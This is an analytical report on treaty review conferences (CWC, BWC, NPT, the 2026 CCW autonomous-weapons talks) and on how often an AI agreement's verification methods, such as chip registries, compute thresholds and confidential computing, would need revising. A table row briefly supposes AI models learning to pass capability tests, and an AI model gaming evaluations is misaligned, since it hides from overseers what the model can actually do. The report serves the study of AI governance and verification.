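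In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) rejects as "self-soothing" the argument that the treaty can do without agreed outcomes because its daily technical work continues. Elbahtimy argues that a treaty's strength comes from its political authority and its parties' willingness to keep investing in it, and that three failures in a row to agree an outcome have weakened both. Chatham House warns more generally that a treaty that cannot maintain its credibility will be less able to provide the stability it was meant to protect.

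This could affect the inspectors in at least three ways. They need governments to accept additional protocols, which remain optional. They need money and intelligence from member states. And when a country obstructs them, they need enough governments on the Board and in the Security Council to back them. Each depends on governments believing that the treaty is worth some sacrifice, and many parties without nuclear weapons already complain that the nuclear powers are not keeping their promise to disarm.

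The argument is plausible, but it is hard to separate the effect of a failed conference from that of the disputes that made it fail. The war over Iran's nuclear programme would have damaged inspections there even if diplomats in New York had reached consensus, and a consensus text that hid such a dispute would not have restored access. Chatham House itself concludes that review conferences should not be the main place to judge ongoing crises, and cites 1985, when the United States and the Soviet Union set aside serious disputes to reach agreement.

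The next conference is due in 2031, so if political support for inspection is falling, the Board's votes will probably show it sooner. The 2025 finding against Iran passed comfortably, but almost a third of members abstained.

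## Why do review conferences seldom settle verification methods, and what do they do well?

The parties to the CWC, BWC and NPT have held 25 review conferences since 1975, and they changed a verification method themselves at only three. The last column of the table shows the most the parties did at each conference: decided on a change, mandated work on one, endorsed a change that another body had made or begun, or left methods untouched. A general call for better verification counts as untouched.

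| Treaty | Year | Substantive final document? | Verification methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | 2003 | Yes | Mandated: Council to work on how staff select OCPFs |
| CWC | 2008 | Yes | Untouched |
| CWC | 2013 | Yes | Untouched |
| CWC | 2018 | No | Untouched |
| CWC | 2023 | No | Untouched |
| BWC | 1980 | Yes | Untouched |
| BWC | 1986 | Yes | Decided: yearly information returns |
| BWC | 1991 | Yes | Decided: wider returns (also mandated an expert study of verification) |
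| BWC | 1996 | Yes | Endorsed: protocol talks already under way |
| BWC | 2001–02 | In part: annual meetings only | Untouched |
| BWC | 2006 | Yes | Untouched |
| BWC | 2011 | Yes | Decided: simpler forms for the returns |
| BWC | 2016 | In part: no work programme | Untouched |
| BWC | 2022 | In part: no article-by-article review | Mandated: working group |
| NPT | 1975 | Yes | Untouched |
| NPT | 1980 | No | Untouched |
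| NPT | 1985 | Yes | Untouched |
| NPT | 1990 | No | Untouched |
| NPT | 1995 | In part: separate decisions, no agreed review | Endorsed: stronger IAEA safeguards |
| NPT | 2000 | Yes | Endorsed: Additional Protocol |
| NPT | 2005 | No | Untouched |
| NPT | 2010 | In part: agreed action plan, president's own review | Endorsed: Additional Protocol |
| NPT | 2015 | No | Untouched |
| NPT | 2022 | No | Untouched |
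| NPT | 2026 | No | Untouched |

All three decisions concerned the BWC's yearly information returns, which no other body could have changed. Under the CWC and NPT, other bodies can change verification methods, and no review conference has ever decided to change them.

The parties left verification methods unchanged at 16 conferences, but at eight of those they adopted at least part of a final document. Deadlock therefore explains only half of these cases. In the other half, the parties could have written a change into that document, but they left the matter to others or did not raise it.

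### One party can block

Most of the failed conferences are recent. Through 2013, the parties adopted a full final document at 12 of 18 conferences and part of one at three more. At the seven conferences since then, they have adopted two partial documents and no full ones. The usual explanation for a failed conference is that consensus gives every party a veto, but the custom of consensus is as old as the conferences, so it does not by itself explain why failure has become more common.

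Governments have become more willing to use the veto, and both the United States and Russia have blocked documents. But seven conferences are a small sample, and disputes over the wars in Syria, Ukraine and Iran account for four of the five outright failures. Consensus may work again in a calmer period, but treaty drafters cannot count on having one.

### Unrelated disputes share the document

A veto does more damage when a single document covers every issue. In 2023, the CWC's parties lost nearly finished language on industry inspections because of an unrelated dispute about Syria.

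Splitting up the document has helped. When the NPT's parties did this in 1995 and 2010, they backed stronger safeguards without agreeing on a review of the treaty. Three of the five partial documents in the table dealt with a verification method, compared with six of the 12 full ones. On these small numbers, parties do not seem to lose progress on verification when they settle for a partial text.

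Passing the uncontroversial parts of a document separately does not always work. In 2026 the NPT president tried to save just a decision on the review process, and three countries refused. A government that is holding out for something else in the document loses its leverage once the uncontroversial parts have passed, so it has a reason to block those too.

### Deletion and deferral

Richard Guthrie distinguished two kinds of consensus in his account of the end of the 2022 BWC conference, *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2023). In "consensus by deletion", the president removes whatever a party will not accept. In "consensus by deferral", the parties leave the question to a later meeting.

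Deletion makes a text vaguer even when the conference succeeds, and this weakens verification language, which must be specific to be useful. Deferral is harder to judge, because giving a group a mandate can be a sensible way to handle a technical question. The table contains three such mandates: the BWC expert study of 1991, the CWC request on plant selection in 2003 and the BWC working group of 2022. None has yet led governments to adopt the method it was supposed to produce. The 1991 mandate came closest to achieving its purpose, probably because the experts had a narrow scientific question to answer and did not have to negotiate the answer.

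### Diplomats with a few weeks

Time is not the main constraint on review conferences, because extra days do not change what a government is willing to accept. An NPT review conference lasts about four weeks, while the 2022 BWC conference lasted three and the 2023 CWC conference lasted one. Yet the NPT does not have the best record, as its parties have adopted a full final document at only three of 11 conferences.

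Time and expertise limit the kind of change a conference can make. Delegates could not have written the OPCW's plant-scoring formula or the IAEA's Additional Protocol in a few weeks while also debating disarmament and trade. The information returns were much simpler, but the 1986 conference agreed only on what governments should report. Scientific and technical experts met in the spring of 1987 to work out the forms.

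Preparation can also be limited. The president of the 2022 BWC conference took the job four months before it opened. CBW Events reported that delegates were exhausted by the final week. Guthrie had never seen so many weeks of arms control meetings in one year, because governments were catching up on those the pandemic had postponed.

### What a missed conference costs

The NPT's parties last agreed on a text about safeguards in 2010 and can next do so in 2031, a gap of 21 years. The corresponding gap for the CWC is 15 years, from 2013 to 2028.

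These gaps affected inspectors less than the dates suggest, because the IAEA and OPCW could keep changing their methods. The BWC's parties had no such body, and their work on verification stopped for two decades after 2001. The harm from a failed conference depends mostly on whether another body can act before the next conference.

The long wait also makes failure more likely. A government that cares about an issue will not get another chance to put it in a final document for five years, so it pushes harder and has more reason to block a document that leaves the issue out.

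### Attempts at repair

Yearly meetings are the most common remedy. They work well under the CWC, whose annual session can decide anything a review conference can, but the BWC's annual meetings have mostly been limited to discussion.

The NPT's parties tried something similar in 1995. They agreed to meet in each of the three years before a review conference and make recommendations to it. They have not agreed on substantive recommendations at any of these preparatory meetings.

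In 2022 the NPT conference failed to adopt a final document but set up a working group on strengthening the review process. The group met in Vienna in July 2023. One widely supported idea was for the nuclear-weapon states to report on what they had done under the treaty and answer questions about their reports. But the group worked by consensus and ended without agreed recommendations. An attempt to revive the subject at the end of the 2026 conference also failed for lack of consensus. A government that benefits from its veto can use it to block reform of the process.

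The 2026 president also changed the drafting process by circulating a complete text early on. At earlier conferences, three main committees had usually negotiated separate texts, which the president combined near the end. Bandarra (2026), in *No Consensus, Again*, credits the conference with procedural innovation but concludes that disagreements over compliance, disarmament, regional security and the review process itself prevailed. Delegates could see from the early draft where they disagreed while there was still time to negotiate, and they used that time to make the passages on safeguards less specific.

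### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

The review conference closest to AI so far was the seventh for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), held in Geneva in November 2026. The treaty has 128 parties and no inspectors, and it restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The main question was whether to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control. The parties had not yet agreed on whether there should be binding rules, so they were not debating how to verify them.

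An expert group did the preparatory work for the review conference. The fifth CCW review conference had set up the group, and in 2023 the parties told it to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging what kind it would be (UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Its mandate ended that year, so the review conference had to decide what would happen next. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

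A dispute over who could speak nearly stalled the CCW review conference. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that two annual CCW meetings had ended the week before without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted to limit observer organisations to a single slot at the end of the day, and to let any party have that slot stopped if a speaker was too political. Its main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which had been using its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also reports that Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on its first day in a dispute over observers' rights.

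According to Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026), the other parties got around the veto by continuing informally, without the observers. It is less clear whether the dispute also prevented a full review of how the treaty is working. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) describes a UN draft report that records the adoption of a final declaration on 20 November. But the article appeared that afternoon, while delegates were still negotiating, so UN staff may have written that part of the draft in advance.

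Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The table follows the proposed mandate through the week, using the reconstruction in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

| Time | What the text would have had the parties do |
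|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions, with its legal force left open |
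| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties agreed to extend the talks by two years and "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Reuters also reported, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (The Jerusalem Post), that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

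Russia did most of the visible blocking, but other countries also opposed a treaty. Stanciuc reports that, according to EU diplomats, the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules. One country's veto can spare others from defending the same position in public.

Campaigners called the mandate empty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward in a press release that appears in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss view has some merit, because the experts' previous task was to list elements of an instrument and their new one is to write it. The parties also asked the group to report back in 2028 instead of at the next review conference, which shows that a five-year cycle need not set the pace. But the group still works by consensus,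 so Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028.

The supporters of a treaty accepted the weak text because they feared ending up with nothing. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who also chairs the BWC working group, told reporters that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). A deadline therefore puts more pressure on governments that want an agreement than on those content without one.

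### Would voting help?

A vote might have produced a different mandate in Geneva. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and if at least 86 of them were CCW parties, they had two-thirds of the membership. But the CCW cannot settle a dispute by majority vote, even one about its agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus there has gone from an aspiration to a requirement "without which action is impossible".

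Both the CWC and the rules of procedure for NPT review conferences allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance as a last resort, but no review conference of either treaty has adopted a final document by such a vote.

Whether a vote improves verification depends on who must carry it out. OPCW staff could act on the 2018 vote about identifying attackers in Syria because the Conference can instruct them, but a vote at an NPT conference would not bind the IAEA. If a new method requires governments to open laboratories or declare more, an outvoted government can refuse, and the others would then need a way to enforce the decision.

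The dispute over the 2018 vote also helped prevent that year's review conference and the next one from agreeing on final documents. The supporters may in effect have given up two final documents to gain one new power. This was still a net gain for verification, since those documents would probably have added little to inspections. A treaty with no annual session or council to keep its methods up to date would have lost more by such an exchange.

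A more limited reform would allow votes only on procedure. In Geneva, a majority could then have adopted the agenda on the first day and let the observers speak. The reform would have stopped one government from holding up the conference over the order of speakers, though it would not have changed the final mandate.

The other option is to leave and negotiate elsewhere. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process on autonomous weapons, modelled partly on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A separate process lets willing governments agree on stricter rules, which may also influence countries that stay out. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. Inspectors have no right to visit a country that has not accepted them, so a treaty without the main producers is a poor basis for verification.

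### What review conferences do well

Every party to a treaty can take part in its review conferences. Each of the three treaties has more than 180 parties, but only a few dozen countries sit on the IAEA's Board or the OPCW's Council. A small country with a chemical plant or a research reactor may go years without a seat on either body, though it is still subject to their decisions. At a review conference it can question a method, and if it accepts the method there, it will find it harder to object when the inspectors arrive.

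A secretariat cannot give itself this kind of legitimacy. A text that all parties had accepted would have been a good answer to Russia's complaints in 2026 about the IAEA's reforms. The NPT's parties gave the Additional Protocol that kind of support in 2000.

Review conferences also set deadlines, as the 1995 NPT conference did for the reform of safeguards. The CCW's expert group had three years for its report and adopted it about ten weeks before the review conference. Annual meetings put less pressure on delegates, who can wait for the next one. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks. The meeting's decisions included the dates for the next year's sessions.

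A review conference can also give an expert group a mandate to do work that the conference could not do itself. The BWC's parties创 created the 1991 expert study this way, and the CCW's parties created the group on autonomous weapons. Neither has produced binding rules, but the 1991 experts left a list of measures that negotiators could use, and the CCW group has given governments a text to start from. A mandate seems most useful when the question is technical, the experts have a deadline, and someone has the power to act on their answer.

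Some benefits of a review conference don't appear in its final document. Guthrie argues that a conference brings political attention and lets delegates build contacts and compare experience. Those contacts could also help an inspectorate if officials who met at a conference later have to arrange a visit or clear up an odd declaration. At the BWC's 2022 conference, about 40% of the delegates were women, a higher share than at earlier conferences, although the parties deleted every reference to gender to reach consensus.

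Review conferences occasionally produce new law. The CCW's parties adopted their ban on blinding laser weapons at their first review conference, in 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. The ban covered one narrow category of weapon that few governments were counting on. Autonomous weapons are a much harder case, because the major military powers are already investing in them and forces have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

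## Would a five-year cycle keep up with AI chips and training methods?

Limits on autonomous weapons would be very hard to verify, because armies can move the weapons and have good reasons to hide how they work. Limits on the data centres where companies develop the most advanced AI look more practical. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report led from Oxford University, concludes that governments could not verify such limits today but could after about five years of serious work. Building the first verification system could therefore take as long as one review cycle, during which the technology would keep changing.

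### What inspectors would check

Companies train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. They need additional chips for inference, which means running the finished model for its users. An agreement could cover the number of AI chips in each country, the data centres that hold them, and the size and kind of training runs. Harack and colleagues build most of their methods around chips because governments can count them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

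Governments could track chips with a registry that lists each chip's identity and owner from the factory onwards. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips there against the registry. They could identify a chip by a secret digital key stored inside it, or by photographs of a patch of glitter glued to it, since the glitter's pattern is very hard to copy.

New chip generations would make the registry outdated. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A registry that counted the chips but used the old figure for computing power per chip would have missed about a sixth of the third quarter's computing power.

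Growth in the number of chips would also make inspections less effective. Suppose a secret project hides 10,000 chips among 10 million at declared sites. Inspectors who pick chips at random must examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one from the project. If the declared stock grows to 100 million, they must examine about 30,000. The parties could keep the same inspection method, but they would have to increase the number of checks and probably the budget.

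Data centres are easier to find than chips. Satellite images and electricity grid data can reveal a large site that a government has not declared. These methods would work less well if companies learned to spread one training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume this will be possible with little loss of efficiency, so they want verification to cover small data centres as well as large ones. A company could also split a large run into a thousand small jobs, so they suggest testing a random sample of small jobs too.

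Electricity is also only a rough guide to a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI puts one Amazon data centre used by Anthropic at about 1.1 gigawatts and the equivalent of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, although Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes today's largest sites as approaching a gigawatt. An inspector who judged the two sites by their power supply alone could misjudge their computing capacity by a factor of two.

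The hardest thing to check is what the chips are doing. A satellite image can't show whether a data centre is training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to find out without exposing a company's secrets:

- **Confidential computing** is a feature of some existing chips. It keeps code and data hidden from everyone, including the owner of the hardware, and produces evidence of which program ran.
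- **Network devices**, which governments would have to develop, would record the traffic between chips as cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from some data. It does not reveal the data, but if the company later hands the data over, inspectors can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has changed anything.

In both cases, the tests would take place in a neutral data centre that the governments built and guarded together.

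New chips could weaken both methods, because a new design may contain new security flaws and network devices have to cope with faster connections. But they can also help. Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its H100 generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. It advertised the next generation, Blackwell, as able to run the feature across large clusters at close to normal speed. A long wait for a conference could therefore delay better methods and prolong the use of bad ones.

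Staff interviews and whistleblower protection depend least on the technology, but they are less reliable because a government can restrict access to the people who know about a violation.

### How fast is the hardware changing?

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling about every nine months. If that continued, a quarter's sales would provide about 16 times as much computing power after three years and 100 times as much after five. One per cent of a quarter's sales would then provide about as much computing power as a whole quarter's sales do now. A gap in the registry that looked harmless at one review conference could therefore leave enough computing power unregistered for a major project by the next.

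The table applies the same arithmetic to other Epoch AI estimates. The figure for the largest data centre comes from Epoch AI's record of the biggest sites since August 2024, and the figures for training runs and value for money come from its trends page.

| What is growing | Current rate | Growth over 3 years | Growth over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 16-fold | 100-fold |
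| Computation used to train leading language models | 5-fold a year | 125-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 35-fold | 380-fold |
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.49-fold a year | 3.3-fold | 7.3-fold |

These are not forecasts. In 2023, computing power sold per quarter was growing about sixfold a year. A negotiator who had extended that rate would have expected 216-fold growth in three years, almost 14 times what the current rate gives. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time of global AI computing capacity at seven months. That would mean 380-fold growth in five years, nearly four times as much as October's nine-month estimate implies. (Part of the difference may be in what the two estimates measure, since the October one covers only newly sold chips.)

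Rising costs may also slow the growth. The cost of training the leading models is increasing about 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would be over 500 times today's level in five years. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks the main trends it tracks will probably continue through 2030. An agreement should therefore work under a wide range of growth rates, including a sudden slowdown.

Nvidia's H100 led the surge in AI chip sales in 2023. By January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By October 2026 Nvidia had begun to ship the next generation, Rubin. If an AI agreement had held a review conference in 2023, as the CWC did, the parties would probably have written its inspection methods for the H100, and they would not meet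 to revise them until 2028.

### What happens to a fixed compute threshold?

Many proposals for AI agreements use a compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a training run falls under a rule, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without approval. The four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

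A threshold like this stands in for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year across five tests of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

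Improvements in chips explain little of this price drop, because a dollar spent on chips buys only about 1.5 times as much computing power as it did the year before. That leaves an almost ninefold drop each year unexplained. Competition may account for some of it, since Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. But much of it probably comes from models needing less computation to give an equally good answer. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives lower figures, with prices falling 5- to 10-fold and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year.

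Prices measure the cost of using a model, while the threshold applies to training. The evidence on training also suggests a decline, but is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined the models that had reached each level of ability with the least computation, and found a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold between 2023 and 2025. It expected about 20-fold for the following year. An earlier estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was about threefold a year.

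The table uses these rates to estimate how long Scher and colleagues' thresholds would remain effective. It starts with a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, the limit of the ban, and shows how long it would take before a company could train an equally capable model with less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which training is not monitored.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until the model drops below 10²² FLOP |
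|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years |

At all but the slowest of these rates, a model could go from the edge of the ban to no monitoring within one five-year cycle. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, and their draft also restricts research into better algorithms and allows the thresholds to change. The research restriction would slow the fall if governments could enforce it.

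The higher rates probably can't continue for long. *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though their designs are fairly similar. The likely explanations are better training data and algorithms that bring larger gains in larger runs. If the gains depend on scale, a company limited to small runs would benefit less than the averages suggest.

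A company can also reduce the computation it needs through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computation used to train the larger model. If a threshold counts only the new training run, a company could use an existing powerful model to train a similar one well below the limit.

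A fixed threshold can also become too low. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, in five years they would be about 3,000 times as large as today's. Ordinary commercial models would then cross a limit set at the size of today's largest run, and inspectors would have to spend time on runs that nobody worries about.

Changing the number would not solve every problem, because companies now get more out of a model after its initial training. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's combined index of abilities has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing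 capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running agents depends partly on memory and the connections between chips, which a count of FLOP does not measure.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports disagreement over whether a threshold should include computation used after initial training or while a model is in use. Including it would require companies to record and declare new kinds of information. A committee could lower a threshold quickly, but changing what companies must count would need negotiation and probably new equipment.

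### How long would a needed change wait?

A simple calculation gives a sense of the delay. Suppose that conferences take place every T years, and that each has a chance q of success. If the need for a change arises at a random moment, the next conference is T/2 years away on average. If it fails, the parties wait another T years. The average number of failures before the first success is (1 − q)/q, so the average wait is:

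T/2 + T(1 − q)/q

Three of the CWC's five review conferences agreed on a final document. If future conferences succeed at the same rate (q = 0.6) and meet every five years, the average wait for an agreed document is 2.5 + 5 × 0.4/0.6, or about 5.8 years. The wait would be much longer at the NPT's rate, because its parties adopted a full final document at only three of 11 conferences, and at least part of one at five.

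| Time between conferences | CWC record (3 of 5) | NPT record, partial documents included (5 of 11) | NPT record, full documents only (3 of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.8 years | 8.5 years | 15.8 years |
| 3 years | 3.5 years | 5.1 years | 9.5 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |

Holding review conferences more often would speed up changes more than making each one more likely to reach agreement. Yearly conferences with the NPT's poor record of agreement would still produce a change sooner than five-yearly conferences with the CWC's better record. Even if every five-yearly conference succeeded, the average wait for a change would be two and a half years, which is longer than it might take a model to drop out of monitoring in the example above.

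Waits would also vary widely around the average. With the CWC's success rate and a five-year cycle, 60% of needed changes would go through at the next conference. Another 24% would take between five and ten years, and the remaining 16% would take more than ten.

This calculation is only illustrative and rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that each conference's outcome is independent of the last. In practice disputes persist, as the CWC's parties found in 2018 and 2023, and yearly meetings would be even more likely to fail several times in a row over the same dispute. Meeting every year would therefore help less than the table suggests. The second assumption is that some conferences will succeed. All five CWC and NPT review conferences since 2013 ended without a substantive final document, and if that record continues, the formula has no finite answer.

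The calculation also assumes that a successful final document contains the needed change, but most past documents did not change a verification method. If only half of the CWC's successful documents had included the needed change, q would drop to 0.3 and the wait under a five-year cycle would rise to about 14 years.

Putting a change into practice takes more time. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design and install new verification devices outside the chips in as little as several months. A new mechanism inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware, because chip companies would have to design it, factories make it and data centres buy it.

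### What changes slowly

The case for a five-year cycle is stronger than the growth rates suggest, because some things inspectors would rely on change much more slowly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A new competitor would need years to match either company, so a method that tracks ASML's machines and the output of advanced chip factories could probably last a full cycle.

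Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could cover most of it by dealing with these five American companies. They would have to deal with China separately, since Huawei builds data centres with its own chips.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, which gives other governments a chance to notice it before it opens. Five years would still be a long gap between conferences, as a company could plan and finish two such sites one after the other in that time. But governments would still find them in much the same way, by looking for very large buildings with very large power supplies.

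An agreement's aims should last longer than its technical details. An AI agreement could state its ban in general terms, as the BWC does, for example by banning the training of systems that humans may be unable to control. It could leave the numbers and technical tests to a document that is easier to change. The aim would still apply if a new training method made a threshold obsolete.

Good design can also make the methods last longer. Harack and colleagues assumed fast progress in algorithms and training spread over many sites, and chose methods that should work anyway. For example, a network device that records commitments to all the traffic between chips does not depend on how a company trains its models. If training changes, inspectors need new rules about what to look for in the data, but they can keep the device.

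Fast growth does help in one way, by spreading new verification features quickly. Suppose a rule put a better verification feature in every new AI chip. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips with the feature would hold half of all AI computing power after nine months and about 94% after three years. The older chips would still matter, because together they would have as much computing power as the whole world had when the rule began, minus that of any chips that had broken or been scrapped. Better algorithms would also let their owners do more with them every year.

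Changing the rules too often would also cause problems. Chip designers work years ahead and could not follow requirements that changed every few months. Companies would have less reason to install expensive equipment if it might soon be useless, and a government could use constant revision as an excuse for not complying.

### Which methods could wait five years?

The table sorts the main methods by how often the parties would probably need to revise them. The intervals are rough estimates based on the rates above.

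| Revision needed | Method | What would make it necessary |
|---|---|---|
| At once, whenever someone finds a flaw | Secret keys, encryption and confidential computing | A way to forge a chip's identity or read protected data |
| Every few months to a year | Compute thresholds and the rules for what counts towards them | Cheaper training, distillation, more computation after training |
| Every few months to a year | Tests of what a model can do | Models that master the old tests or learn to pass them |
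| About once a year | List of chips in the registry, with the computing power of each | New chips, including powerful graphics cards for consumers |
| About once a year | Number of chips and small computing jobs that inspectors check | Growth in the total, training split into smaller jobs |
| Every two or three years | Network devices and procedures for inspecting data centres | New chip generations and faster connections |
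| Every two or three years | Size at which a data centre must be declared | More computing power per site, training spread over many sites |
| Every five years or more | Tracking of chipmaking machines and advanced factories | A new supplier or a different way of making chips |
| Every five years or more | Satellite searches, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Mostly political changes |

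The methods that inspectors could leave unchanged for five years mainly show where chips come from and where large data centres are. They reveal much less about what companies do with the chips, which poses most of the danger. A government could pass every check in the last two rows while a company on its territory trained a banned model in a declared data centre.

Even the slow methods could stop working suddenly. The most powerful graphics cards for video games are already nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues, and millions of people own graphics cards. If engineers learned to train advanced models across large numbers of them, tracking data centres would miss much of the world's useful computing power. Inspectors could do little about cards people already owned, and the parties would need to decide quickly whether to restrict new ones.

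## What could revise an AI agreement's verification methods between conferences?

Some of an AI agreement's verification methods could go out of date within months, so its drafters have to decide who may revise them between conferences. The existing drafts let technical staff or national institutes change a method first, but differ on which governments can then confirm or cancel the change.

### A draft treaty with an emergency power

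The most detailed revision rules are in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft would ban the development of such AI, cap the size of training runs and create an agency modelled on the OPCW. All parties would sit in a Conference that meets at least once a year. A 15-member Executive Council would oversee a Technical Secretariat led by a Director-General. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the Executive Council's seats, and the other ten would be elected.

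Article III, on the agency, and *Article XIV*, on revision, together provide four ways to change the rules.

| What changes | Who decides | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that counts as covered, and the limits on research, when delay poses a security risk | The Director-General, for 30 days | None |
| The same items for longer, and other technical definitions and inspection methods | The Council, on a proposal from the Secretariat | A majority of members voting, after up to 24 hours of seeking consensus |
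| Annexes | The Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Not stated |
| The main text, including the purpose of each article and the voting rules | All the parties, if a third of them first support considering the change | No party against |

It would therefore be easy to change the treaty's numbers but very hard to change its aims. That makes sense for a technology that moves this fast, but the text leaves some important questions open.

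The amendment rule is the least clear. Paragraph 4 of the draft's Article XIV requires every party to accept an amendment. Under paragraph 5, if the Council recommends a proposal, the changes count as approved unless a party rejects them within 90 days. Silence probably counts as acceptance, so an amendment could bind a government whose parliament had never voted on it. The CWC has a similar 90-day rule, but only for annex changes, and its Conference can still approve a change after an objection. The draft has no such step, so a single objection would presumably defeat the proposal.

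The routes also overlap. The Conference controls the annexes, which would contain many technical definitions, yet the Secretariat and the Council can change technical definitions without the Conference. Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a change is technical or fundamental. If the Secretariat wanted to count the computation a trained model uses to answer questions, supporters would call this a new definition, and opponents would call it a new purpose that needs an amendment.

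A majority of the Council could raise the thresholds as easily as lower them, although the notes on Article XIV present the difficulty of amendment as a protection against pressure to relax them. It would take two-thirds of the Council to let medical AI projects exceed the training limit, but only a majority to raise the limit for everyone. The draft also doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing an emergency change every 30 days after the Council has failed to approve it.

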